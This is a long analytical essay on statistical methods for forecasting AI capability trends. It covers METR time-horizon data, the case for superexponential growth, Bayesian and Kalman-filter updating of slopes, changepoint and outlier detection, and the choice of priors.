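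Hilton wrote that careful evidence of superexponential growth in mathematics would seriously weaken the case for exponential growth elsewhere, but no such evidence is available yet. A single solved problem is AI's best result out of many attempts, while a time horizon requires success on half the problems of a given difficulty. A reader pointed out that Brown's dates were also off, since AI passed the last three benchmarks within about ten months. The mathematics version of the Epoch Capabilities Index showed no clear acceleration apart from a possible jump with GPT-6 Astra. Hilton replied that steady growth in the index could still be compatible with accelerating growth measured in human working time.

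### Must growth eventually become superexponential?

Another argument for a superexponential trend is that if AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its time horizon should be infinite, but an exponential trend is finite on every date. This argument doesn't depend on the recent measurements. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a superexponential trend mainly for this reason, and models AI's contribution to AI research separately.

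Lifland's intuition is that later doublings in task length should be easier than earlier ones, because longer tasks eventually stop requiring new skills. A ten-hour programming task often takes more planning and error correction than a one-hour task, but someone who can make steady progress for a million years hardly needs a new skill to continue for ten million.

Hilton objects that even a very reliable system sometimes fails. If it succeeds on 99% of million-year tasks, it will succeed on only about 90% of projects made up of ten such tasks in a row. At that failure rate, its 50% horizon is 69 million years, which is still finite. Lifland found this objection important. METR also scores absolute success instead of comparing AI with people, so flawed or ambiguous tasks could keep even a perfect system's horizon finite. A critic whom AI Futures Project answered similarly argued that any finite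 system has a finite horizon, even if it keeps growing.

These are good objections to a hyperbola, but they don't show that growth will stay exponential. A quadratic or a power law also speeds up without reaching infinity.

The larger problem is that Lifland's argument doesn't establish when the trend would bend. The argument is strongest for very long projects, but it is compatible with a bend at a horizon of 40 hours, one working year or 100 working years. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours and the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the horizon will reach one working year in about 20 months and 100 working years in about 44, so the trend could stay exponential until 2030. In *Time horizon limitations* (2026), METR's Thomas Kwa accepts the general argument but says there is little data on how superexponential the growth will be. Lifland's argument is a reason to give superexponential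 curves some prior weight, but not to treat the newest high point as the start of the bend.

Forecasts are very sensitive to this choice. The AI Futures model has a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the one before. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this parameter alone can move the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of a leading company's coding, from 2028 to 2049. By contrast, adding Opus 4.6 to the seven-model trend shortened the doubling time by six days. The assumed shape therefore affects a long forecast far more than any one measurement does. METR's simpler alternative has 8 parameters instead of 33 and avoids this dependence.

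The trend could also bend downward. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that time horizons grow at a rate proportional to the growth rate of computing power, so their growth will slow when companies can no longer expand compute as fast. Under OpenAI's compute projections, AI reaches 80% reliability on one-month tasks seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. The AI Futures model also includes slower compute growth, which partly offsets its superexponential trend.

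### When the scale is uneven

Whether a trend is exponential also depends on the units. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced the logarithm of human time in METR's logistic curve with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which they fitted to the data and constrained never to fall. In a second version, they also estimated a separate difficulty for every task.

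The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes comes from this spline. Both versions predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than a logistic curve with a shared steepness, on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

Steady progress can look like acceleration if difficulty rises more slowly with human time over part of the task range. Suppose ability rises by 2 units a year, and each doubling of human time makes tasks 1 unit harder, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it makes them only a quarter of a unit harder. The time horizon would double every 6 months until it reached 2 minutes, every 1.5 months from there to 30 minutes, and every 6 months after that. An analyst with data only up to 30 minutes would see growth become four times as fast, and a superexponential curve would fit well. But its forecasts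 would be too high as soon as models passed 30 minutes and growth slowed again.

This distortion affects METR's published trend less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly match METR's log horizons (R² = 0.996). Because METR's method assumes an even scale, its horizons behave like a measure of ability. The flat stretch therefore doesn't explain why METR's trend has been steeper since 2024.

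The assumption that difficulty rises evenly with human time could matter more for the next few years. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the difficulty curve may have new flat or steep stretches for tasks longer than METR's 30-hour limit, which this assumption would hide. Lifland in effect predicts that the curve will flatten for very long tasks. It hasn't flattened up to 30 hours, although most of the evidence near that limit comes from tasks whose lengths experts guessed. METR's newer, longer tasks could show whether it flattens beyond that, but only if METR estimates their difficulty from AI results instead of making the same assumption.

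## Updating the trend with a prior instead of refitting it

A standard refit treats the newest measurement as no less reliable than the others and assumes that the slope has never changed. Bayesian updating lets an analyst drop both assumptions. They start with a prior, a probability distribution for the trend's level and slope based on earlier evidence. Updating the prior with the new measurement gives a posterior, which becomes the prior for the next AI model.

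### Predict, compare, adjust

Let L be the trend's level at the last model's release date, as a base-2 logarithm of the horizon, and b its slope in doublings a year. A new model comes out g years later, so the trend predicts L + g·b. If the measurement is r doublings above that prediction, the analyst adjusts the slope in proportion:

new slope = old slope + K · r

K = C / V

K is called the gain. C is the covariance of the slope and the prediction, which measures how strongly the two vary together under the prior. V is the total variance of the prediction, u² + v² + m², the same sum as in the test for surprise: uncertainty in the line, scatter around it and measurement error. If the prior treats level and slope as independent, with standard deviations σ_L and σ_b, then

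C = g·σ_b²

u² = σ_L² + g²·σ_b²

To see why the gain is this ratio, suppose the analyst will move the slope by some fixed multiple K of the residual. Averaged over all the trends and errors that the prior allows, the squared error left in the slope is

σ_b² − 2K·C + K²·V

This is smallest when K = C/V. If all the distributions are normal, the adjusted slope is exactly the posterior mean, and the slope's remaining variance is σ_b² − C²/V. The gain for the level follows the same formula, with the covariance of level and prediction in place of C.

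### One high model, measured well or badly

Suppose the prior slope is 3 ± 0.5 doublings a year, the level is uncertain by 0.3 doublings, and the scatter is also 0.3. A new model released 0.2 years later measures one doubling above the prediction. C is 0.2 × 0.5², or 0.05. With a measurement error of 0.9, V is 0.10 + 0.09 + 0.81 = 1.00. With an error of 0.3, V is 0.28.

| | Measurement error 0.9 | Measurement error 0.3 |
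|---|---|---|
| Slope gain | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| New slope (doublings a year) | 3.05 | 3.18 |
| New doubling time (4.0 months before) | 3.93 months | 3.78 months |
| Rise in the trend's level at the new date | 0.10 doublings | 0.36 doublings |
| Wait for 8 doublings (32.0 months before) | 31.1 months | 28.9 months |
| Slope uncertainty afterwards | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Even a perfect measurement would only shorten the doubling time to 3.68 months. An error of 0.5 doublings per year in the slope changes the prediction by 0.1 doublings over 0.2 years, so it can't explain much of a residual of one doubling. The slope is almost as uncertain after the update as before it.

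The same method estimates the new model's own capability, with a gain of (u² + v²)/V, which is 0.19 for the noisy measurement and 0.68 for the precise one. If the trend predicted 16 hours and the test measured 32, the best estimate of the model's true horizon is about 18 hours in the noisy case and 26 in the precise one. For Claude Opus 4.6, predicted at 6.9 hours and measured at 12, the best estimate is about 7.8 hours, or 8.6 using only the shorter side of its lopsided interval.

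Ajeya Cotra's January forecast can serve as the prior. Her 20th percentile for the end of 2026 was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.84 doublings. Suppose half a doubling of that was uncertainty about the current level and the rest was about the slope. Opus 4.6's measured 12 hours was 0.9 doublings above her median path, with a measurement error of 0.93 doublings. That result should have moved her end-of-2026 median from 24 hours to about 28. If the measurement had been exact and models never strayed from the trend, the median would have risen to 52 hours. Her new guess of over 100 hours must therefore also reflect other evidence, or a different prior.

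### When the update is the same as a refit

An ordinary refit is the special case with a flat prior, which favours no slope or level over any other, and equal errors for all models. Suppose n old models each have a total error variance of s². Starting from a flat prior, they give the ordinary least-squares line. With d and Sxx defined as before, the covariance of its slope with its prediction for the new model is s²·d/Sxx, and the variance of that prediction is s²·(1/n + d²/Sxx). If the new model also has an error variance of s², the gain is

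K = (d/Sxx) / (1 + 1/n + d²/Sxx) = d / ((1 + 1/n)·Sxx + d²)

This is the formula for adding one point to an old line. The s² cancels, so an ordinary refit moves the line just as far whether the measurements are all precise or all noisy.

If the new model's error variance is q times that of the old models, the 1 in the first denominator becomes q. This gives the same result as weighted least squares, which divides each squared residual by that model's error variance before summing. In the example with ten old points, if the old models have typical errors and the new one is measured as imprecisely as Opus 4.6, q is 2.7 and the doubling time falls from 4.0 months to 3.9 instead of 3.7. Weighting Opus 4.6 this way in the seven-model line shortens the doubling time from 139 days to 136 instead of 133. Model G, with an error of 1.1 doublings, would shorten its trend's doubling time from 4.0 months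 to 3.96 instead of 3.6.

The weights should account for the scatter as well as the measurement error. With a scatter of 0.3 doublings, a model measured to within 0.3 doublings should get five times the weight of one measured to within 0.9. Using measurement error alone would raise that to nine times, which gives too much influence to a few well-measured models that may be unusual.

When the level and slope come from a fitted line, their errors are correlated. If the true slope is steeper than the estimate, the line is probably also too low at its newer end. For ten evenly spaced points, the correlation is 0.84. A new model above the line is then evidence for both a higher level and a steeper slope, so the slope changes more than it would without the correlation. With a correlation of 0.6 in the worked example, the doubling time falls to 3.83 months with the noisy measurement and 3.49 with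 the precise one, compared with 3.93 and 3.78 with no correlation. An analyst who takes the level and slope from the same fit should therefore include their covariance in the prior.

### The probability of a break

So far the slope has been uncertain but constant. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that it doubled just after the last old model. The new model would then be expected 0.6 doublings above the old line, so a measurement one doubling high misses this forecast by only 0.4. Bayes' rule compares how probable the measurement is under each hypothesis:

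odds of a break afterwards = odds before × (probability density with a break / density without one)

The ratio in brackets is 1.5 for the noisy measurement and 4.4 for the precise one. The odds of a break start at 1 to 9, so its probability rises from 10% to 14% with the noisy measurement and to 33% with the precise one.

A second new model, another 0.2 years later, is much more informative because the two hypotheses' predictions are further apart by then. If the slope has doubled, the second model should be 1.2 doublings above the original line.

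| Second model's height above the original line | Probability of a break, errors of 0.9 | Probability of a break, errors of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet measured | 14% | 33% |
| 0 | 7% | 3% |
| 1 doubling | 19% | 40% |
| 2 doublings | 42% | 97% |

The table leaves out a one-off jump. Suppose the prior gives 10% to a doubled slope, 10% to a jump of one doubling, and 80% to no change. If measurements are precise and two models in a row land one doubling above the trend, the jump is the most probable explanation, at 46%, and the doubled slope has 23%. If the second model instead lands two doublings above the trend, the doubled slope is the most probable, at 71%, compared with 97% when the jump was not an option.

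The dispute over Anthropic's index involves the same hypotheses. Mowshowitz accepts that a single step at Claude Mythos Preview could fit the public models alone, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's November assessment rule this out. Including those models also raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, began with a prior of a substantial jump plus moderate acceleration from Anthropic's own use of the model. A line with a jump and a slope 1.63 times the old one matched METR's graph well. This acceleration is smaller than METR's because the jump explains part of the rise.

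The average slope is a poor summary when the trend may have broken. After the one precise measurement, the average is about 4.2 doublings a year, but the true slope is probably close to either 3.2 or 6.3. A clearer forecast gives a 67% chance that 8 more doublings will take about 29 months and a 33% chance that they will take about 14.

### Slopes that drift

The pace of progress may also change a little all the time. A local linear trend allows for this by adding a small random change to the slope between releases:

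level now = level at last release + g · slope at last release

slope now = slope at last release + random change

The Kalman filter, an algorithm engineers use to track moving objects, performs the update for this model. Before each prediction, it increases the uncertainty in the slope to allow for drift, and after each measurement, it uses the gains to correct its estimates.

If the slope is constant, the gain keeps shrinking as data accumulate. With 50 models spaced 0.2 years apart, a newest model one doubling above the trend changes the slope by 0.01 doublings a year. If the slope drifts, the gain levels off. When the slope typically changes by 0.5 doublings a year over the course of a year, and the models have typical measurement errors, the gain settles at 0.31, about the same as in a straight-line fit to the latest nine models. If the newest model is measured as imprecisely as Opus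 4.6, its gain is only 0.14.

The worked example's prior also looks reasonable under this model. The uncertainty settles at about 0.5 doublings a year for the slope and 0.34 doublings for the level, although the two have a correlation of 0.64.

A drifting trend can hide a large acceleration, because each forecast already includes part of it. Suppose the slope rises from 3 to 6 doublings a year over three years. Once the filter has adjusted to the steady rise, each new model is on average 0.65 doublings above its forecast, which is less than one standard deviation. No single model would look surprising, even though the doubling time fell from four months to two. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for detecting breaks in AI progress, therefore recommends a baseline from a fixed period. An analyst can forecast with the drifting trend and use a fixed one to measure how much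 the pace has changed.

### Slopes that jump

A changepoint model assumes that the trend stays the same for a while and then changes abruptly. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes the standard Bayesian version, which tracks the run length, the number of observations since the last change. For each possible run length, the algorithm calculates how probable the new observation is, using only the data from that run. It multiplies that probability by the prior probability that the run continues or ends, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The forecast averages the predictions for all the run lengths, weighted by their probabilities.

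The hazard is the prior probability that a run ends. At five releases a year, a hazard of 10% means one break every two years on average. Adams and MacKay used a hazard of 1 in 250 on 4,050 measurements from a borehole, where abrupt changes marked new layers of rock. With that much data, a somewhat wrong hazard does little harm. A capability trend may have only a dozen models, so the choice of hazard matters more.

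The method also treats the parameters before and after a change as independent. This is too pessimistic for AI trends, since the new slope is probably at least partly related to the old one. A better prior might centre the new slope on the old one and allow it to be half or twice as steep.

### When the high point may be an outlier

A bad measurement can look like a break. The borehole data that Adams and MacKay and many others analysed already excluded very low readings from a malfunctioning probe, according to *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers* (Fearnhead and Rigaill, 2016). On the raw data, a standard method based on squared errors could not distinguish the faulty readings from new layers of rock.

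Fearnhead and Rigaill looked for the set of breaks that minimises the total misfit plus a fixed penalty for each break. They proved that if the misfit of a single point can grow without limit, a sufficiently extreme point always gets a segment of its own. Capping each point's misfit prevents this, because every segment must then contain more points than the penalty divided by the cap. For example, with a cap of 4, reached at two standard deviations, and a penalty of 10, a segment needs at least three models. Their proof concerns changes in level, but the cap limits short segments in the same way when the slope changes, because a new segment can reduce each point's misfit by at most 4. But the method also misses a real change until the third model arrives.

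Another option is to replace the normal distribution of errors with Student's t-distribution, which makes large errors more probable. With four degrees of freedom, a common choice, a point's pull on the line grows until the point is about two typical errors from the line, then shrinks. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers*, from satellite monitoring, describes a more explicit approach.

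That 2021 paper calculates the probability that a recent point was an outlier alongside the probability of each run length, so later data can settle whether it was an outlier or a real change. *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2023) instead changes the update so that extreme points have limited influence.

None of these methods can distinguish an outlier from a break in the trend using one new AI model, because either would produce a high point. They only determine which explanation the analyst favours until the next model arrives.

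### Averaging over curve shapes

An analyst who is unsure whether the trend is a straight line or a curve can give each shape a prior weight, update the weights with Bayes' rule, and combine the forecasts. One new measurement usually changes the weights very little. Suppose a straight line and a quadratic start with equal weight and predict values a quarter of a doubling apart. If the new measurement lands exactly on the quadratic's prediction, the quadratic's weight rises from 50% to 51% for the noisy measurement and to 53% for the precise one.

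A forecast that combines several trend shapes should also show each shape's own range, because the combined date can fall outside one of them. For example, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* gives average dates for a 125-year horizon under a straight line and a quadratic. The midpoint of those two dates is about the end of March 2031, which is earlier than the straight line's entire 95% interval.

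The accuracy of past forecasts is a better basis for the weights than closeness of fit. Epoch AI scored eight trend shapes mainly on how well they predicted the following six months. On the three measures that showed acceleration, the best shape was a pair of separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with a jump between them. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several other shapes did almost as well, so Epoch reported a set of good shapes for each measure, including any that beat the leader in at least 5% of tests with some data removed. However, its fits gave every AI model equal weight, so the noisiest measurements had as much influence as the best ones.

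### Fitting tasks, models and trend together

All the calculations above reduce an AI model's test results to one horizon and one standard deviation. A joint model instead estimates task difficulty, each AI model's ability and the trend in ability together, directly from the successes and failures. Lopsided uncertainty and errors shared by several AI models then carry through to the slope automatically.

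*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study of AI on labour-market tasks, includes the release date in the success curve. Its pooled version assumes that the curve shifts steadily over time without changing steepness, and estimates that failure rates halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years. Such a model also needs a term for each AI system's deviation from the trend. Without one, a thousand test runs of the newest system would count as a thousand independent pieces of evidence about the trend's slope, although they all come from one release.

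Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the Bayesian model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The model estimates capabilities and benchmark difficulties jointly but assumes nothing about release dates, so its scores are safe to use in a separate trend. If it had already pulled each score toward a trend, fitting a line to the scores would use the trend twice and make progress look too smooth. Fitting a line to each of many random draws from the posterior is best, because it preserves the errors that AI models share. The published intervals cover 90%, so their width should be divided by 3.29 to get a standard deviation, not by the 3.92 used for 95% intervals.

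Results from joint models still depend on the models' assumptions. Moss's reanalysis gave 80% horizons about a tenth as long as METR's. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar Bayesian model had given 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. The statistician thought the results probably differed because Moss had treated tasks with measured human times and tasks with guessed ones as equally noisy.

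### Can the prior decide the answer?

With so few models, the prior can have a large effect. The table repeats the worked example with different priors. The break column again assumes a slope uncertainty of 0.5.

| Slope uncertainty in the prior | Doubling time, error 0.9 | Doubling time, error 0.3 | Prior chance of a break | Chance afterwards, error 0.9 | Chance afterwards, error 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
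| 0.25 | 3.98 months | 3.94 months | 5% | 7% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 3.93 months | 3.78 months | 10% | 14% | 33% |
| 1.0 | 3.76 months | 3.29 months | 20% | 27% | 52% |

Across these priors, the doubling time varies by only about a week with the noisy measurement and by almost three weeks with the precise one. In both cases the chance of a break depends mostly on the prior, so anyone who reports that chance should also report either the prior they used or the ratio (1.5 or 4.4) that readers can apply to their own.

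Refitting also relies on priors, but they are harder to notice. An ordinary refit assumes equal errors and no chance of a break in the trend, and starting the record in 2024 amounts to assuming that earlier models are irrelevant. A large number of test runs doesn't make the choice of prior much less important. Moss skipped a check of different priors partly because there was so much data, but thousands of task results from a small number of models provide far more information about the tasks than about the trend.

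A confident prior can substantially change an estimate. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has sped up by a factor of 1.9, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If we use that range as a prior for METR's ratio, with a 50% chance that it contains the true value, combining the two on a logarithmic scale gives a speedup of 1.3. A prior three times as wide gives 1.6. METR's estimate is 1.9 standard deviations above what the narrower prior predicted, which suggests that the prior was too narrow.

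A tight prior can hide a real change in slope for a long time. Suppose the slope doubles from 3 to 6, and over the next year five precisely measured models fall exactly on the new line. An analyst who assumed a constant slope and started from 3 ± 0.1 would still estimate 3.15. Starting from 3 ± 0.5 would give 4.7, and from 3 ± 1 would give 5.5. This is a practical risk because later data confirmed METR's tentative six-model estimate of faster growth in 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

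Widening the prior would make every ordinary fluctuation shift the slope estimate more. A fairly narrow prior with a separate chance of a break works better. In this example, a 10% chance of a doubled slope would grow to more than 99% within the year.

### Errors that models share

The table for a second high model assumed that the two measurement errors were independent. If the two models share half of their error variance, for example because both were lucky on the same long tasks, a second model one doubling above the trend leaves the chance of a break at 14% instead of raising it to 19%. If the second model is two doublings above the trend, the chance is 36% instead of 42%.

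Such overlaps are common. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence behind AI forecasts, found that repeated observations depended heavily on a few sources. In METR's graph of Anthropic's index, dprkay noticed that two unreleased models had the same dates as public ones and scored within 1.7 points of them. Each pair was probably two versions of the same underlying model, so counting them as separate releases would make the new slope look more certain than it is.

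When METR retests a model, the later horizon should replace the earlier one in the calculation if the two come partly from the same tasks, as Opus 4.5's horizons from the old and new suites do. The analyst then has to repeat the updates from the point where the earlier horizon was used. If the errors are independent and the slope is constant, updating one model at a time gives the same answer as analysing all of them together.

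### Setting the prior from past forecasts

The published uncertainty in a slope is a sensible minimum for the prior's width, because it usually assumes that the slope won't change. Ho and colleagues estimated the slope of the capabilities index with a standard error of about 10%, or 0.3 on a slope of 3. Allowing for an independent drift of 0.4 widens the prior's standard deviation to 0.5. Their check on past data supports some allowance for change, since a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated later progress.

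Walk-forward forecasts test all the assumptions together. If the assumed errors are the right size, the squared surprises should average about 1. For the five models from o3 to Opus 4.5, they average 0.46, so the forecasts missed by about two thirds as much as expected. This gives no reason to add more drift, although errors shared by several models may have made the forecasts look better than they were. The average surprise was +0.5, about one standard error above zero, which is weak evidence that the forecasts were too low.

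Past breaks in the trend give a rough estimate of the chance of a new break at each release. There have been two since early 2023, counting the acceleration in 2024 and a possible one in late 2025. At five releases a year, that is about 10% per release, or about 5% if the count starts in 2019. Two breaks are too few to make either figure reliable, so it makes sense to run the update with both. After one noisy measurement that is one doubling above the trend, the chance that the slope has doubled is 14% with the 10% prior and 7% with the 5% prior.
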